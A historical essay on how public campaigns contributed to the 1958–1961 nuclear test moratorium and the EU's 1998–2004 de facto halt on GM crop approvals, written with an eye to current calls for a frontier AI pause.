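# Technology moratoria won by public campaigns: the nuclear test halt of 1958–1961 and the European halt on GM approvals of 1998–2004

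## What was halted, by whom and for how long

A moratorium, or halt, is a suspension meant to be temporary, whether or not a law requires it. Governments have occasionally imposed one on a technology that they were advancing and that much of the public had come to fear. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the halt held until September 1961. The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified organisms from late 1998 to May 2004. Campaigners had demanded both, but how far their campaigns caused the halts is open to dispute.

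The two episodes have become relevant again because campaigners now demand a halt to frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training stronger ones. A model at the frontier one year soon becomes an ordinary product.

### Nuclear tests and fallout

A nuclear test is an explosion set off to find out whether a weapon works and what effects it has. In an atmospheric test, the device explodes in the open air, for instance on a tower or a barge, or after a drop from an aircraft. The fireball vaporises the device and, if it is low enough, draws up soil or coral. This material condenses into radioactive particles called fallout. The heavy particles come down within hours, mostly downwind of the site. The finest particles from a large explosion reach the upper atmosphere, where winds can carry them around the world for months or years before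 they settle.

Fallout often fell on people who were not citizens of the country that ran the test. In the mid-1950s Soviet scientists found about as much strontium-90 in western Russia as there was in the eastern United States. The body takes up this component of fallout in place of calcium, and it passes from grass to milk to bone. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a tentative official American estimate from 2001 that fallout exposure may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, though scientists still argue about the effect of low doses.

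In an underground test the device explodes in a deep shaft or tunnel, and if the rock holds, almost no fallout escapes. The method costs more and was rare before the halt. The United States carried out 22 such tests between 1951 and 1958, and the other two powers carried out none. Underground tests are also harder for other countries to detect. Debris from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where anyone can sample it, while an underground test produces mainly a tremor that looks much like a small earthquake. A government could end fallout and go on developing weapons by moving its tests underground. A comprehensive test ban, which would stop underground tests too, raised the problem of verification, meaning how each party checks that the others have stopped.

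The halt of 1958 covered both kinds of test. The Soviet Union had already announced its own halt on 31 March 1958. Burr and Montford call that step unilateral, while *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes it as conditional on the United States and Britain doing the same. The moratorium began later, since all three governments rushed through tests in September and October, before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961, about 34 months. President Dwight Eisenhower had originally offered one year. France took no part and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

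### GM crops and the EU approval procedure

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), the main EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) until October 2002, defined a GMO more broadly, as an organism with genetic material "altered in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or recombination. Most of the crops in dispute had one or both of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a particular weedkiller, so farmers can spray it over the whole field. Insect-resistant "Bt" plants make a protein, originally from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that kills certain pests.

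The directive gave two reasons for common rules. The first, which resembles the complaint about fallout, was that living organisms can reproduce and cross frontiers, with effects that may be irreversible. The second was that different national rules would obstruct trade within the common market.

To run a field trial, a company needed consent from the authority of the country where the trial would take place. Other countries could comment but had no vote. To sell a GMO or its seed, the company had to send an application with an environmental risk assessment to the authority of the country where it wanted to sell first. That authority had 90 days to reject the application or forward it with a favourable opinion to the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission passed it to all the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If none did, the first authority gave its consent and the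 product could be sold throughout the Union.

If national authorities could not settle an objection among themselves, the decision moved to the European level. *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2002), a Commission fact sheet reprinted by Times Higher Education, describes the steps that followed. The Commission consulted its scientific committees and, if they were favourable, put a draft approval to a committee of member-state representatives. If that committee did not support the draft, it went to the Council, where national ministers vote. Approval there required a qualified majority, which is well above half of the weighted votes. If the Council did not act within three months, the Commission could adopt the approval itself.

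A group of states large enough to deny the qualified majority (a blocking minority) could therefore keep the Council from approving anything, but formally it could not stop the Commission from doing so afterwards. A halt of several years required both a blocking minority and a Commission that chose not to use its power to approve.

Under this system the EU authorised 18 GMOs between October 1991 and October 1998. It then authorised none, and 13 applications were waiting in October 2002.

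| | Nuclear test halt | GM approval halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | The EU, through a group of member states and the Commission |
| What stopped | All nuclear test explosions, atmospheric and underground | Approval of new GMOs for sale or growing |
| What stayed allowed | Designing, building and deploying weapons; laboratory experiments short of a full nuclear explosion | GMOs with an earlier approval; field trials with national consent; some processed foods, on simple notification |
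| Start | November 1958 | October 1998 (last approval) or June 1999 (ministers' declarations) |
| End | 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing | May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM maize for import |
| Legal form | Parallel statements by three governments; no treaty | De facto; no legal act |
| What replaced it | More than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, then the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 | Stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing, with approvals again possible |

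The directive left field trials to national authorities, so the deadlock at European level did not affect their approval. One entry in the table therefore conflicts with a common account, repeated in Enviweb's *Chronology of EU Moves on Gene Crops and Foods*, a Reuters history of the halt, that the EU also refused experimental growing.

### Why the dates of the GM halt vary

No government announced the GM halt when it began, so writers date its start by different events. The EU approved its last new GM foods in April 1998. The last live GM plants it authorised before the halt were two carnations, one with a longer vase life and one with altered colour, in October 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. *European Communities* (2006), the report of the WTO panel that heard the case, summarises their requests,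 all of which date the halt from October 1998.

Others start from June 1999, when governments first stated publicly that they meant to hold approvals back. Ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. According to the Canadian government's *Chronology* of the dispute, the declarations "formalized" a halt that had existed since 1998. That may be right, but Canada was a party to the dispute and had an interest in dating the halt earlier. The eight months without an approval before that June could also have been an ordinary delay.

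The WTO panel found that a moratorium was in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* gives October 1998 as the start date in the panel's finding, but this seems to be the complainants' date carried over. The panel's period ends in August 2003 because the WTO established the panel that month. The halt continued until May 2004, when the Commission authorised imports of Bt-11 maize for sale as canned sweetcorn after ministers had failed to decide either way.

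The European halt lasted about five years and seven months counted from the last approval, or just under five years counted from the ministers' declarations. The longer figure is better for measuring how long companies went without an approval, and the shorter one for studying the effect of the ministers' decision.

### How a moratorium differs from a ban, a treaty and a slow procedure

Several EU countries used a safeguard clause in the directive to ban, on their own territory, particular GM crops that the EU had already approved. Nine such cases, in six countries, were open in October 2002. These bans ran alongside the moratorium but were separate from it, and in June 2005, a year after approvals had resumed, EU ministers voted to uphold eight of them.

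No treaty bound the three governments to the test halt of 1958 or set terms for leaving it. Any of them could end it by deciding to resume testing, as the Soviet government did.

The hardest distinction to make is between a moratorium and a slow approval process, and the EU's defence at the WTO depended on it. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. Its lawyers asked what the complainants meant by a "suspension". They argued that the complaints identified no act of suspension, and that mere inaction was no different from a failure to decide, which the complainants had listed as a separate grievance.

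The panel was not persuaded, and a one-page WTO case summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, explains why. The panel found that the halt was general because it applied to every application pending in August 2003, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the Commission, or both had prevented approvals through their actions and failures to act. The panel called the halt a procedural decision to delay final decisions on the products.

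The EU made no decisions on GM applications for years, whereas a slow procedure would still have produced some, at times that depended on the individual file. Scientific advice does not explain the lack of decisions, because the EU's plant committee had objected to only one of the 17 GM plants on which it had given opinions by October 2002. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to give no more approvals until the EU had a stricter system. The Canadian *Chronology* quotes a Commission spokeswoman who came close to agreeing in 2002. "We consider there is no legal basis for the moratorium," she said. "It is a political problem."

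In a de facto moratorium, decision-makers stop acting without any legal act declaring that they have stopped. Some delays during a moratorium can still be ordinary. The panel examined 27 product files individually and found undue delay in 24, so the time taken on the other three was not excessive.

### What it means for a campaign to have won a halt

Campaigners demanded a halt and then got one, but this is weak evidence that they caused it. Whether they did depends on whether the halt would have come at the same time and in the same form without the campaign.

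A campaign might affect only the timing of a halt, by hurrying governments into one they would have reached a few years later anyway, or only its form, by widening it, say from atmospheric tests to all tests. Judging a campaign's effect means imagining events without the organised effort that turned public alarm into demands on governments, but with the causes of that alarm still in place. In 1954, for example, fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which would have frightened people even if no organisation against testing had existed. In practice the alarm and the campaign are hard to separate, so any answer will be a matter of degree.

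Strategic interest is one of several explanations that compete with the campaigns. A government may stop because stopping hurts its opponent more or makes the opponent look bad. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". But one reason he gave, according to the record that Burr and Montford quote, was that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The strategic gain he saw came partly from world opinion, which campaigners were trying to move, so strategy and public pressure were not separate causes in this case.

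The ability to detect secret tests may also have determined the timing. Eisenhower offered to stop testing on 22 August 1958, one day after an international conference of experts finished a fairly encouraging report on detection. On this view, the halt came when governments thought they could check on each other, and protest had less to do with it.

The strongest alternative explanations for the GM halt are institutions and trade protection. The EU's voting rules let a minority of governments hold up approvals, and the same public hostility might have achieved much less if blocking had required a majority. The halt also fell heavily on foreign exporters. Of the 12 pending applications that the Canadian government counted, six were for varieties of canola (a type of oilseed rape) that Canadian farmers already grew commercially. European governments may have found a halt easier to accept because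 farmers in other countries bore much of the cost, whatever European voters thought about GM food.

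## Building public pressure against nuclear tests, 1954–1958

The American government told the public only that it would hold nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1954. Officials wanted to keep the words "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but the first test made that impossible within two weeks.

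### The Bravo test and the *Lucky Dragon*

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, on a reef islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered as a United Nations (UN) trust territory. They expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) estimates that the explosion vaporised about ten million tons of sand, coral and water. Fallout fell on inhabited atolls. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel, but the people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, had to wait two days.

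The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was fishing 14 miles outside the US Navy's danger area. The navy had set the boundaries to keep foreign observers out, without regard to health, and nobody warned the crew that a test was coming. When the boat reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March, its crew was sick from the ash, and the US government could no longer control what the public heard about the test.

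American officials then made matters worse for themselves. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, told a press conference on 31 March that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city". American specialists offered to help treat the crew but refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained. The American embassy in Tokyo asked whether the fishermen had Communist relatives or listened to Communist radio stations, and the Japanese foreign ministry found no such connections. Aikichi Kuboyama, one of the crew, died in September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have aggravated.

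The catch was radioactive too, and without that the dispute might have remained between the two governments. Japanese people ate fish daily and now feared it. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that Bravo made people realise that contamination could reach them through "our food, our water, and our air". This gave people far from any test site a personal reason to object.

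### Nehru's proposal to stop the tests first

On 2 April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, asked for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear test explosions, even if limits on making and stockpiling the bombs had to wait (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). Nehru wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, and India had argued for that at the UN. General disarmament required the great powers to agree on inspection, production and existing stocks. They had agreed on none of these, but they could halt tests first.

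A test ban also looked easier to check. According to Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, the Labour politician John Strachey quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's view that a ban would be "self-policing" because scientists could detect explosions anywhere in the world. That was roughly true of large atmospheric tests, and almost nobody was discussing underground ones in 1955. Prime Minister Winston Churchill declined to support a suspension. Hansard records that a month later his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, pointed out that India's proposal covered only hydrogen bombs.

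Nehru also asked the nuclear powers and the UN to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects, because he thought informed world opinion was the best means of getting a halt. India had little other leverage. The *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) records that the UN commission set up a private subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. A Soviet motion to add India, China and Czechoslovakia lost by ten votes to one. The commission printed India's proposals as an annex to its report. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had already advised against any moratorium. They thought the political gain would be fleeting and the military disadvantages "far-reaching".

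Representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN in April 1954 to end tests in the area or, failing that, to secure precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but defended the tests as serving peace and security. India's UN representative, Krishna Menon, then questioned whether a country could lawfully test weapons in a trust territory. Governments outside both Cold War blocs could not stop the tests, but they could make them harder to defend. The American delegate on trusteeship, Mason Sears, warned his superiors that close allies might not support Washington after another accident like Bravo.

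Some Indians thought the standstill too modest. According to the *Hindustan Times*, the elder statesman C. Rajagopalachari wrote to *The New York Times* that each power should give up nuclear weapons without waiting for the other. In January 1955 he seconded a resolution of the ruling Congress party calling for a total ban on making and using weapons of mass destruction. Campaigners elsewhere would argue for years over whether a halt to tests was enough.

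### Thirty-two million signatures in Japan

In April 1954, 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market. They had lost their customers to fear of contaminated tuna, and they began to collect signatures against the bombs and for compensation. Kenichi Sugawara, who chaired the meeting, had been active in the labour movement since before the war, when it was illegal, and he knew how to print leaflets and mobilise people. Housewives in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, organised a month later. The Japanese campaign is usually said to have begun with them, an account that Nishimoto (1995), in *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, calls "historical lore".

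The Suginami assembly voted unanimously on 17 April for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. In May local groups formed a council under Kaoru Yasui, a professor of international law, and women took petitions round their neighbourhoods and their children's schools. Within a month they had 265,000 signatures, equal to 68 per cent of the ward's population. The national total passed 20 million by the end of the year and eventually reached 32.59 million, about a third of all Japanese.

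Yasui told the council at its first meeting not to call its work part of the "peace movement", because the public associated that label with resistance to the American occupation and to the government. Conservative politicians and trade unionists could therefore work on the same committee. Sugawara similarly said the campaign moved quickly because the fishmongers were defending their livelihoods and were not running a one-sided campaign against America.

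Heiichi Fujii, a Hiroshima businessman, found that the campaign's narrow focus left almost no attention for survivors of the 1945 bombings. One committee member told him that survivors would "stir up a fuss". Fujii and others got medical and financial relief for survivors onto the agenda of a world conference in Hiroshima in August 1955. The conference drew tens of thousands of delegates, most of them Japanese, according to *The Power of Protest*, and led to a permanent national organisation, Gensuikyo. In the 1960s Socialist and Communist leaders fought for control of the movement and split it.

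The Japanese petition was by far the greatest feat of organisation in the international campaign, but its effect on policy is harder to find. In October 1954, while signatures were still coming in, Japan's foreign minister asked the United States to move its tests further away or make them smaller. Japan had more signatures than any other country, but its government did not insist on a halt at that point.

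### Stevenson's election proposal, 1956

In the United States, a test moratorium became a presidential election issue before any large organisation existed to promote it. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, suggested one in April 1956 and returned to the idea on 5 September, but did not make it a regular part of his campaign until October. The Republicans attacked it as a danger to national security.

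Steiner's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* uses declassified records to reconstruct a proposal for a test halt from Eisenhower's own advisers. On 31 August 1956, Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, recommended that the United States announce a one-year halt to hydrogen bomb and other large tests without waiting for the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had approved the draft announcement. The halt would not have disrupted military testing plans, because the country planned no Pacific tests for "well over a year". Eisenhower never acted on the proposal, and in October he told voters that a unilateral announcement would be "foolish".

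On 21 October the administration published a letter in which the Soviet government renewed its call for a halt and remarked that prominent Americans also wanted one. Stevenson seems to have meant that both countries would stop testing, but he was still associated with the Soviet position. Eisenhower won easily, but he had also beaten Stevenson in 1952, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about testing. Politicians nevertheless remembered the proposal as a warning against seeming soft.

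Steiner argues that without Stevenson's proposal Eisenhower would probably have announced Murphy's temporary halt. If so, campaigning for a moratorium delayed one, but the evidence is thin. At a White House meeting on 11 September, advisers agreed that any stop would need an inspection system, and nobody raised Murphy's plan. Steiner infers that Eisenhower had already rejected it, but Eisenhower may have done so because it lacked inspection, regardless of what Stevenson had said six days earlier. Murphy's plan was also a propaganda measure, designed to fill a gap between American test series and leave the government free to resume when it was ready, so Stevenson's proposal prevented a short pause at most.

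### Appeals by scientists and public figures

Well-known scientists had meanwhile begun to speak out, at first more about war than about tests. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war to humanity, which also mentioned fallout. Albert Einstein had agreed to sign it shortly before his death, and nine other scientists signed too. "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest," they wrote. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War, some of them close to their governments, met from 1957 for informal talks on disarmament.

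In April 1957, Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and doctor who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1952, issued a Declaration of Conscience in Oslo that described the damage done by fallout and asked the great powers to stop nuclear tests. A year later, in three talks on Norwegian radio, he argued for banning nuclear arms altogether as a first step towards ending war. The National Association of Educational Broadcasters carried the talks to American listeners in *Peace or Atomic War*.

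The American chemist Linus Pauling turned the scientists' concern into a petition, which he drafted on 15 May 1957 with colleagues at Washington University in St Louis. More than two thousand American scientists responded favourably within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine, and Pauling released it on 3 June. Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". Pauling then took the petition abroad, and in January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen, delivered it to the UN with 9,235 names, including his own. His Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace* (1963), dates the delivery to 15 January, but the bound copy listed in Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013* is dated 13 January, and a California newspaper reported the petition on the 14th, so the earlier date is probably right. In the end, 11,021 scientists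 from 49 countries signed.

The petition made both a health argument and a disarmament argument. The signatories wrote that every test added radiation that would damage health and cause more children to be born with serious defects. They also wrote that an agreement was feasible while only three powers had the bomb, and could be a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

People who had no view on military strategy joined the campaign because of the health argument, which also gave biologists and chemists standing to speak. But a government could answer that argument by moving tests underground or by designing bombs that produced less fallout. Supporters of testing soon promised such "clean" bombs. Pauling replied that these would release more carbon-14 per megaton than ordinary bombs, an objection that did not cover underground tests. Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon that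 persists for thousands of years and enters every living thing.

### The dispute over fallout harm

On 20 February 1958 Pauling debated Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, on San Francisco television. Teller and a colleague, Albert Latter, had just answered the petition in *Life* magazine, arguing that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight and that very small doses of radiation might be helpful. Willard Libby, a chemist on the AEC, claimed that fallout could rise 15,000-fold without hazard, as Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* recounts.

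Pauling told viewers that testing at the current rate would give 15,000 children a year disease-causing mutations. In November, according to Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), he used the same number for the unborn children sacrificed to a single test of a large bomb, and for the living people who would die of leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases for each year of testing.

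Much of the disagreement came from whether people considered total deaths or the risk to each person. The world had roughly 2.9 billion people in 1958, so 15,000 deaths meant a risk of about one in 190,000 per person. Using the same estimate, Teller could call the risk negligible and Pauling could point to 15,000 deaths.

Pauling and Teller also disagreed about whether very low doses of radiation do any harm. Pauling held that harm falls in proportion to the dose but never reaches zero. He could cite broad agreement among geneticists about genetic damage, but he conceded that scientists differed about cancer. Teller said that nobody had proved the damage with "decent and clear statistics". He was correct, but such proof was very hard to obtain, because by Pauling's figures about 4 million children a year were born with gross defects from all causes, and another 15,000 would have raised that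 number by less than half a per cent.

In his debate with Pauling, Teller argued mainly that stopping tests would hand the world to the Soviet Union, and said he valued freedom even above avoiding war. The philosopher Sidney Hook, who sided with him, called the harm from fallout part of "the tragic costs of freedom". Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate* concludes that Teller's arguments appealed more to viewers than Pauling's numbers did. Arms Control Wonk also argues that the appeal to freedom won the debate. Neither cites any measure of what the audience thought.

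Later research has favoured Pauling on cancer. An official American draft study estimated some 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, and the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, judged the study well done, according to the Associated Press' *Report Links Nuclear Tests, Cancer* (2003). The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, an advocacy group, reworked the government data and arrived at about 17,000. In *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, expects at least two million additional cancer deaths worldwide over time from all atmospheric tests, including French and Chinese tests after 1963.

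Nobody has counted these deaths, so researchers calculate them by multiplying an estimated dose by an estimated risk per unit of dose. For very low doses, they base the risk largely on people who received much higher doses. Most radiation scientists accept this method as a reasonable guide. By any of these estimates, Libby's claim was badly wrong, though Teller was right that the risk to any one person was small.

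The evidence for inherited damage, which Pauling stressed most in 1958, is weaker. Long studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found no clear increase in birth defects. Pauling later estimated that more than a million and a half children would have gross defects, mainly from carbon-14 acting over thousands of years. He said the true figures might be five times higher or lower, or off by even more.

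### Membership organisations and the charge of serving Moscow

Pauling had shown how much a respected name and a mailing list could achieve, but membership organisations gave people more to do than sign a petition. In the United States, activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and it grew to 150 chapters. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in early 1958. SANE focused on ending tests, while CND wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. In *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged*, Wittner (2008) counts dozens of similar groups in other countries and describes pacifists who sailed into the test zones to disrupt explosions.

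The campaigners all faced the accusation that they were helping the Soviet Union. Strauss told Eisenhower in early 1956 that talk of ceasing tests "plays into the hands of the Soviets". The accusation was hard to answer because the Soviet government did want a halt and said so often. Within days of the release of Pauling's petition in June 1957, American headlines called him a "Red Fronter" and the test scare "a Communist conspiracy", and Senate investigators announced that they would question him. The State Department also denied him a passport for a time.

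Campaigners dealt with this in different ways. Japanese campaigners kept party labels off their committees. Nehru could point to India's distance from both blocs. Pauling asked for an agreement binding all three nuclear powers and sought signatures on both sides of the Cold War. His petition to the UN carried the names of 2,875 Americans and 3,769 scientists from socialist countries. Those numbers supported his claim to speak for the world's scientists, but his accusers could also cite them against him. The American total had grown by only a few hundred since June. The attacks may have frightened people off, or Pauling may have turned his attention abroad.

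Wittner notes that the physicist Andrei Sakharov and other leading Soviet scientists also appealed to their government to stop testing. They did so as insiders, since Soviet citizens could not form an independent organisation like SANE.

### More tests every year

Public pressure did not slow the testing in these years. Issues in Science and Technology puts the world total at 25 explosions in 1955, 55 in 1957 and nearly 120 in 1958. Historians' counts vary widely. Wittner finds at least 190 tests of all kinds up to late 1958, fewer than Burr and Montford's 231 in the atmosphere alone. But the rise is too steep to be a counting error. Part of the 1958 figure reflects a rush to finish tests before the halt that autumn, so the prospect of a moratorium added to the fallout.

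By 1957 public opinion had shifted, and most Americans told pollsters they favoured a ban. The official American position had shifted too. In 1956 Washington's public policy was that tests could end only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with on-site inspection. By mid-1957 the Eisenhower administration was offering to suspend tests for two years if the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing nuclear weapons. In 1954 Nehru had proposed separating a test halt from limits on the weapons themselves, but the administration still refused to do so.

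## Building public pressure against GM crops in Europe, 1996–1999

In the mid-1990s two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and shoppers bought it with little objection. According to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, public opinion in Britain cautiously favoured GM food in 1996 but had shifted to "sceptical disapproval" by late 1999. By then, opposition had grown in most other EU countries too.

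By 1996, campaigners had been trying for about a decade to interest Europeans in opposing GM crops. Stecklow (1999), in the *Wall Street Journal*, traces their network to a chance meeting in Washington in 1986 between Benedikt Haerlin, a German Green member of the European Parliament, and Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist who had attacked biotechnology since the 1970s. Haerlin later led Greenpeace's international campaign against GM food. But in 1995 some Greenpeace organisers still thought they had started too late to make a difference, and Friends of the Earth was busier with rainforests, climate change and road building.

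### BSE, soya, Dolly and the Pusztai affair

In March 1996 the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness in humans. He said the most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". British officials had spent years assuring people that beef was safe.

Two weeks later the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to tolerate its own weedkiller, Roundup. Only about 2 per cent of the American soya crop was GM that year, but American suppliers mixed it with the rest, and soya went into more than half of all processed foods. *US soyabean ship sailing into a storm* (Arthur, 1996) reported that the first shipload was due in Hamburg in November and that 30,000 foods made with such soya would carry no label. By the following harvest the GM share had reached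 15 per cent, according to Earth First! Action Update's *Greenpeace Occupies Shipment Of Genetic Soya* (1997).

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal. Histories of the controversy often list her among its triggers, because press coverage of biotechnology grew and became more sceptical around that time. Her effect is hard to separate from that of the soya shipments, which had begun three months earlier. Durant and Lindsey name only BSE and soya as the events that unsettled British opinion.

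In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. No other scientists had yet reviewed his results, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* published a letter supporting him from about 20 scientists, which an environmental group had organised. GM food then led the British news for eight to ten days. Other scientists called for an independent check of the results, and Tom Sanders, a professor of nutrition, wrote a very critical review of the experiments in the *Independent*.

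Durant and Lindsey conclude that the letter triggered the uproar but was not its underlying cause, and that some other event might have triggered it instead. The order of events supports their conclusion. The *Daily Mail*, which was competing with the *Express* for circulation, had declared a campaign against GM food on 6 February, and the Conservative opposition had already called for a moratorium. By then the story had also spread beyond science reporting. Political journalists wrote about a third of the news articles on GM food in the first half of 1999, and science and technology journalists a tenth.

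### Why BSE damaged trust in GM food

Although BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, it had given shoppers a reason to doubt officials on any question of food safety. Shoppers cannot test food themselves, so they have to rely on what officials tell them. When a BBC correspondent said on the radio in February 1999 that supporters of GM food considered it well understood, the presenter replied, "Well, they told us that about BSE."

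Greenberg Research, an American polling firm, ran focus groups in Britain for Monsanto. According to a leaked report quoted in edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops*, people became less willing to accept a GM seed when told that British food safety agencies had approved it. A spokeswoman for British retailers told The Independent that Americans trusted their food regulator, while Britain's food crises had left "a general distrust".

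BSE was probably not enough on its own. GM tomato purée sold without trouble from 1995 to 1997, according to The Conversation's *GM foods big biotech is quietly winning the war*, so untroubled sales continued for months after Dorrell's announcement. Shoppers who disliked the purée could choose not to buy it, but they could not avoid the soya because nobody could tell them which foods contained it. The EU introduced labelling rules in September 1998, but these exempted highly refined oils and other ingredients in which laboratories could no longer find the altered DNA or protein.

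### Ship protests, crop destruction and the coalition

Greenpeace had become known for filming its activists in small boats in front of whaling ships, and it used similar tactics against the soya trade. In December 1996 activists tried to stop a 73,000-tonne soya carrier from docking in Britain and hung a banner along its side reading "Floodgate to genetic pollution", according to the campaign website McSpotlight. Others climbed the cranes that were due to unload it. A year later Greenpeace occupied a shipment at Rotterdam, and in February 1999 it dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house in Downing Street.

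These were small operations. Greenpeace had about 15 full-time campaigners on the issue, and its international office budgeted $250,000 for it in 1999. The campaign held no marches as large as those of the nuclear disarmament movement. The theatrical protests were cheap and made good pictures, but at first they seem to have had little effect on the British public. Patrick Holden, the director of the Soil Association, which represents organic farmers and consumers, told Stecklow that in early 1998, more than a year after the first ship protests, most British consumers had only a "vague idea" of GM food. The protests probably did more to prepare journalists and food companies for the argument than to persuade shoppers.

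Some activists destroyed GM crops. More than 40 groups formed in Britain to do this, according to People's World, a left-wing American newspaper sympathetic to them. In France, the leaders of a farmers' union became folk heroes after wrecking a trial field. Activists often worked secretly at night because they wanted to make trials too expensive to run. Peter Melchett, the director of Greenpeace UK, was briefly jailed on remand after an attack in Norfolk in July 1999, but a jury acquitted him and his 27 co-defendants the following year. Courts acquitted many other activists too. The larger organisations and their business allies did not disown the activists who destroyed crops. Malcolm Walker, the chairman of the frozen-food chain Iceland, sent Melchett a cake in prison with a large file inside. The threat of further attacks soon made field trials difficult to run in Britain, and their number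 fell across Europe.

The coalition was unusually broad. The Soil Association was neutral at first, but by 1994 it had decided that GM crops threatened organic farming. The Consumers' Association, church and nature groups, wholefood shops and a hundred chefs and food writers also joined. The environmentalist Teddy Goldsmith said that his family's foundation had helped fund the campaigns by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which put the gifts at about $50,000 each. In June 1998 Prince Charles, the Soil Association's patron, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that genetic engineering of this kind took mankind into "realms that belong to God and God alone".

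Organic farmers and wholefood shops had a commercial reason to join the coalition, since they stood to gain customers from a scare about GM food. Organic food did become much more popular in Britain afterwards. But the biotechnology industry, the main commercial interest on the other side, had far more money.

### The supermarkets withdraw, March 1998 to April 1999

Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets with leaflets and publicity, and gave newspapers its verdict on each chain's policy. But Iceland, the first chain to act, did so largely on its chairman's initiative. In March 1998 it announced that its own-label food would contain no GM ingredients from 1 May. Walker (2019), the chairman, calls this "very much my personal decision" in *We really were Doing It Right on GM food*. He was a member of Greenpeace, but says he joined only so that he could answer people who confused his company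 with the country and wrote to complain about whaling.

Monsanto and the American Soybean Association had maintained that nobody could keep GM and ordinary soya apart. Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reported that the supermarket chain Iceland had found suppliers, mostly in the United States, that would do it. This undermined the claim that shoppers had no practical alternative to GM soya. In May Iceland ran newspaper advertisements that called consumers "guinea pigs" and urged them to lobby other supermarkets and their members of parliament. Walker admits that the policy increased sales.

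The larger chains did not follow at once, but they were already unhappy. In late September 1998, Greenberg Research, working for Monsanto, interviewed managers at six of them. One manager complained that the company had "foisted" GM food on retailers without preparing consumers for it. The pollsters concluded that the chains were "very open to a moratorium" because it would shield them from criticism.

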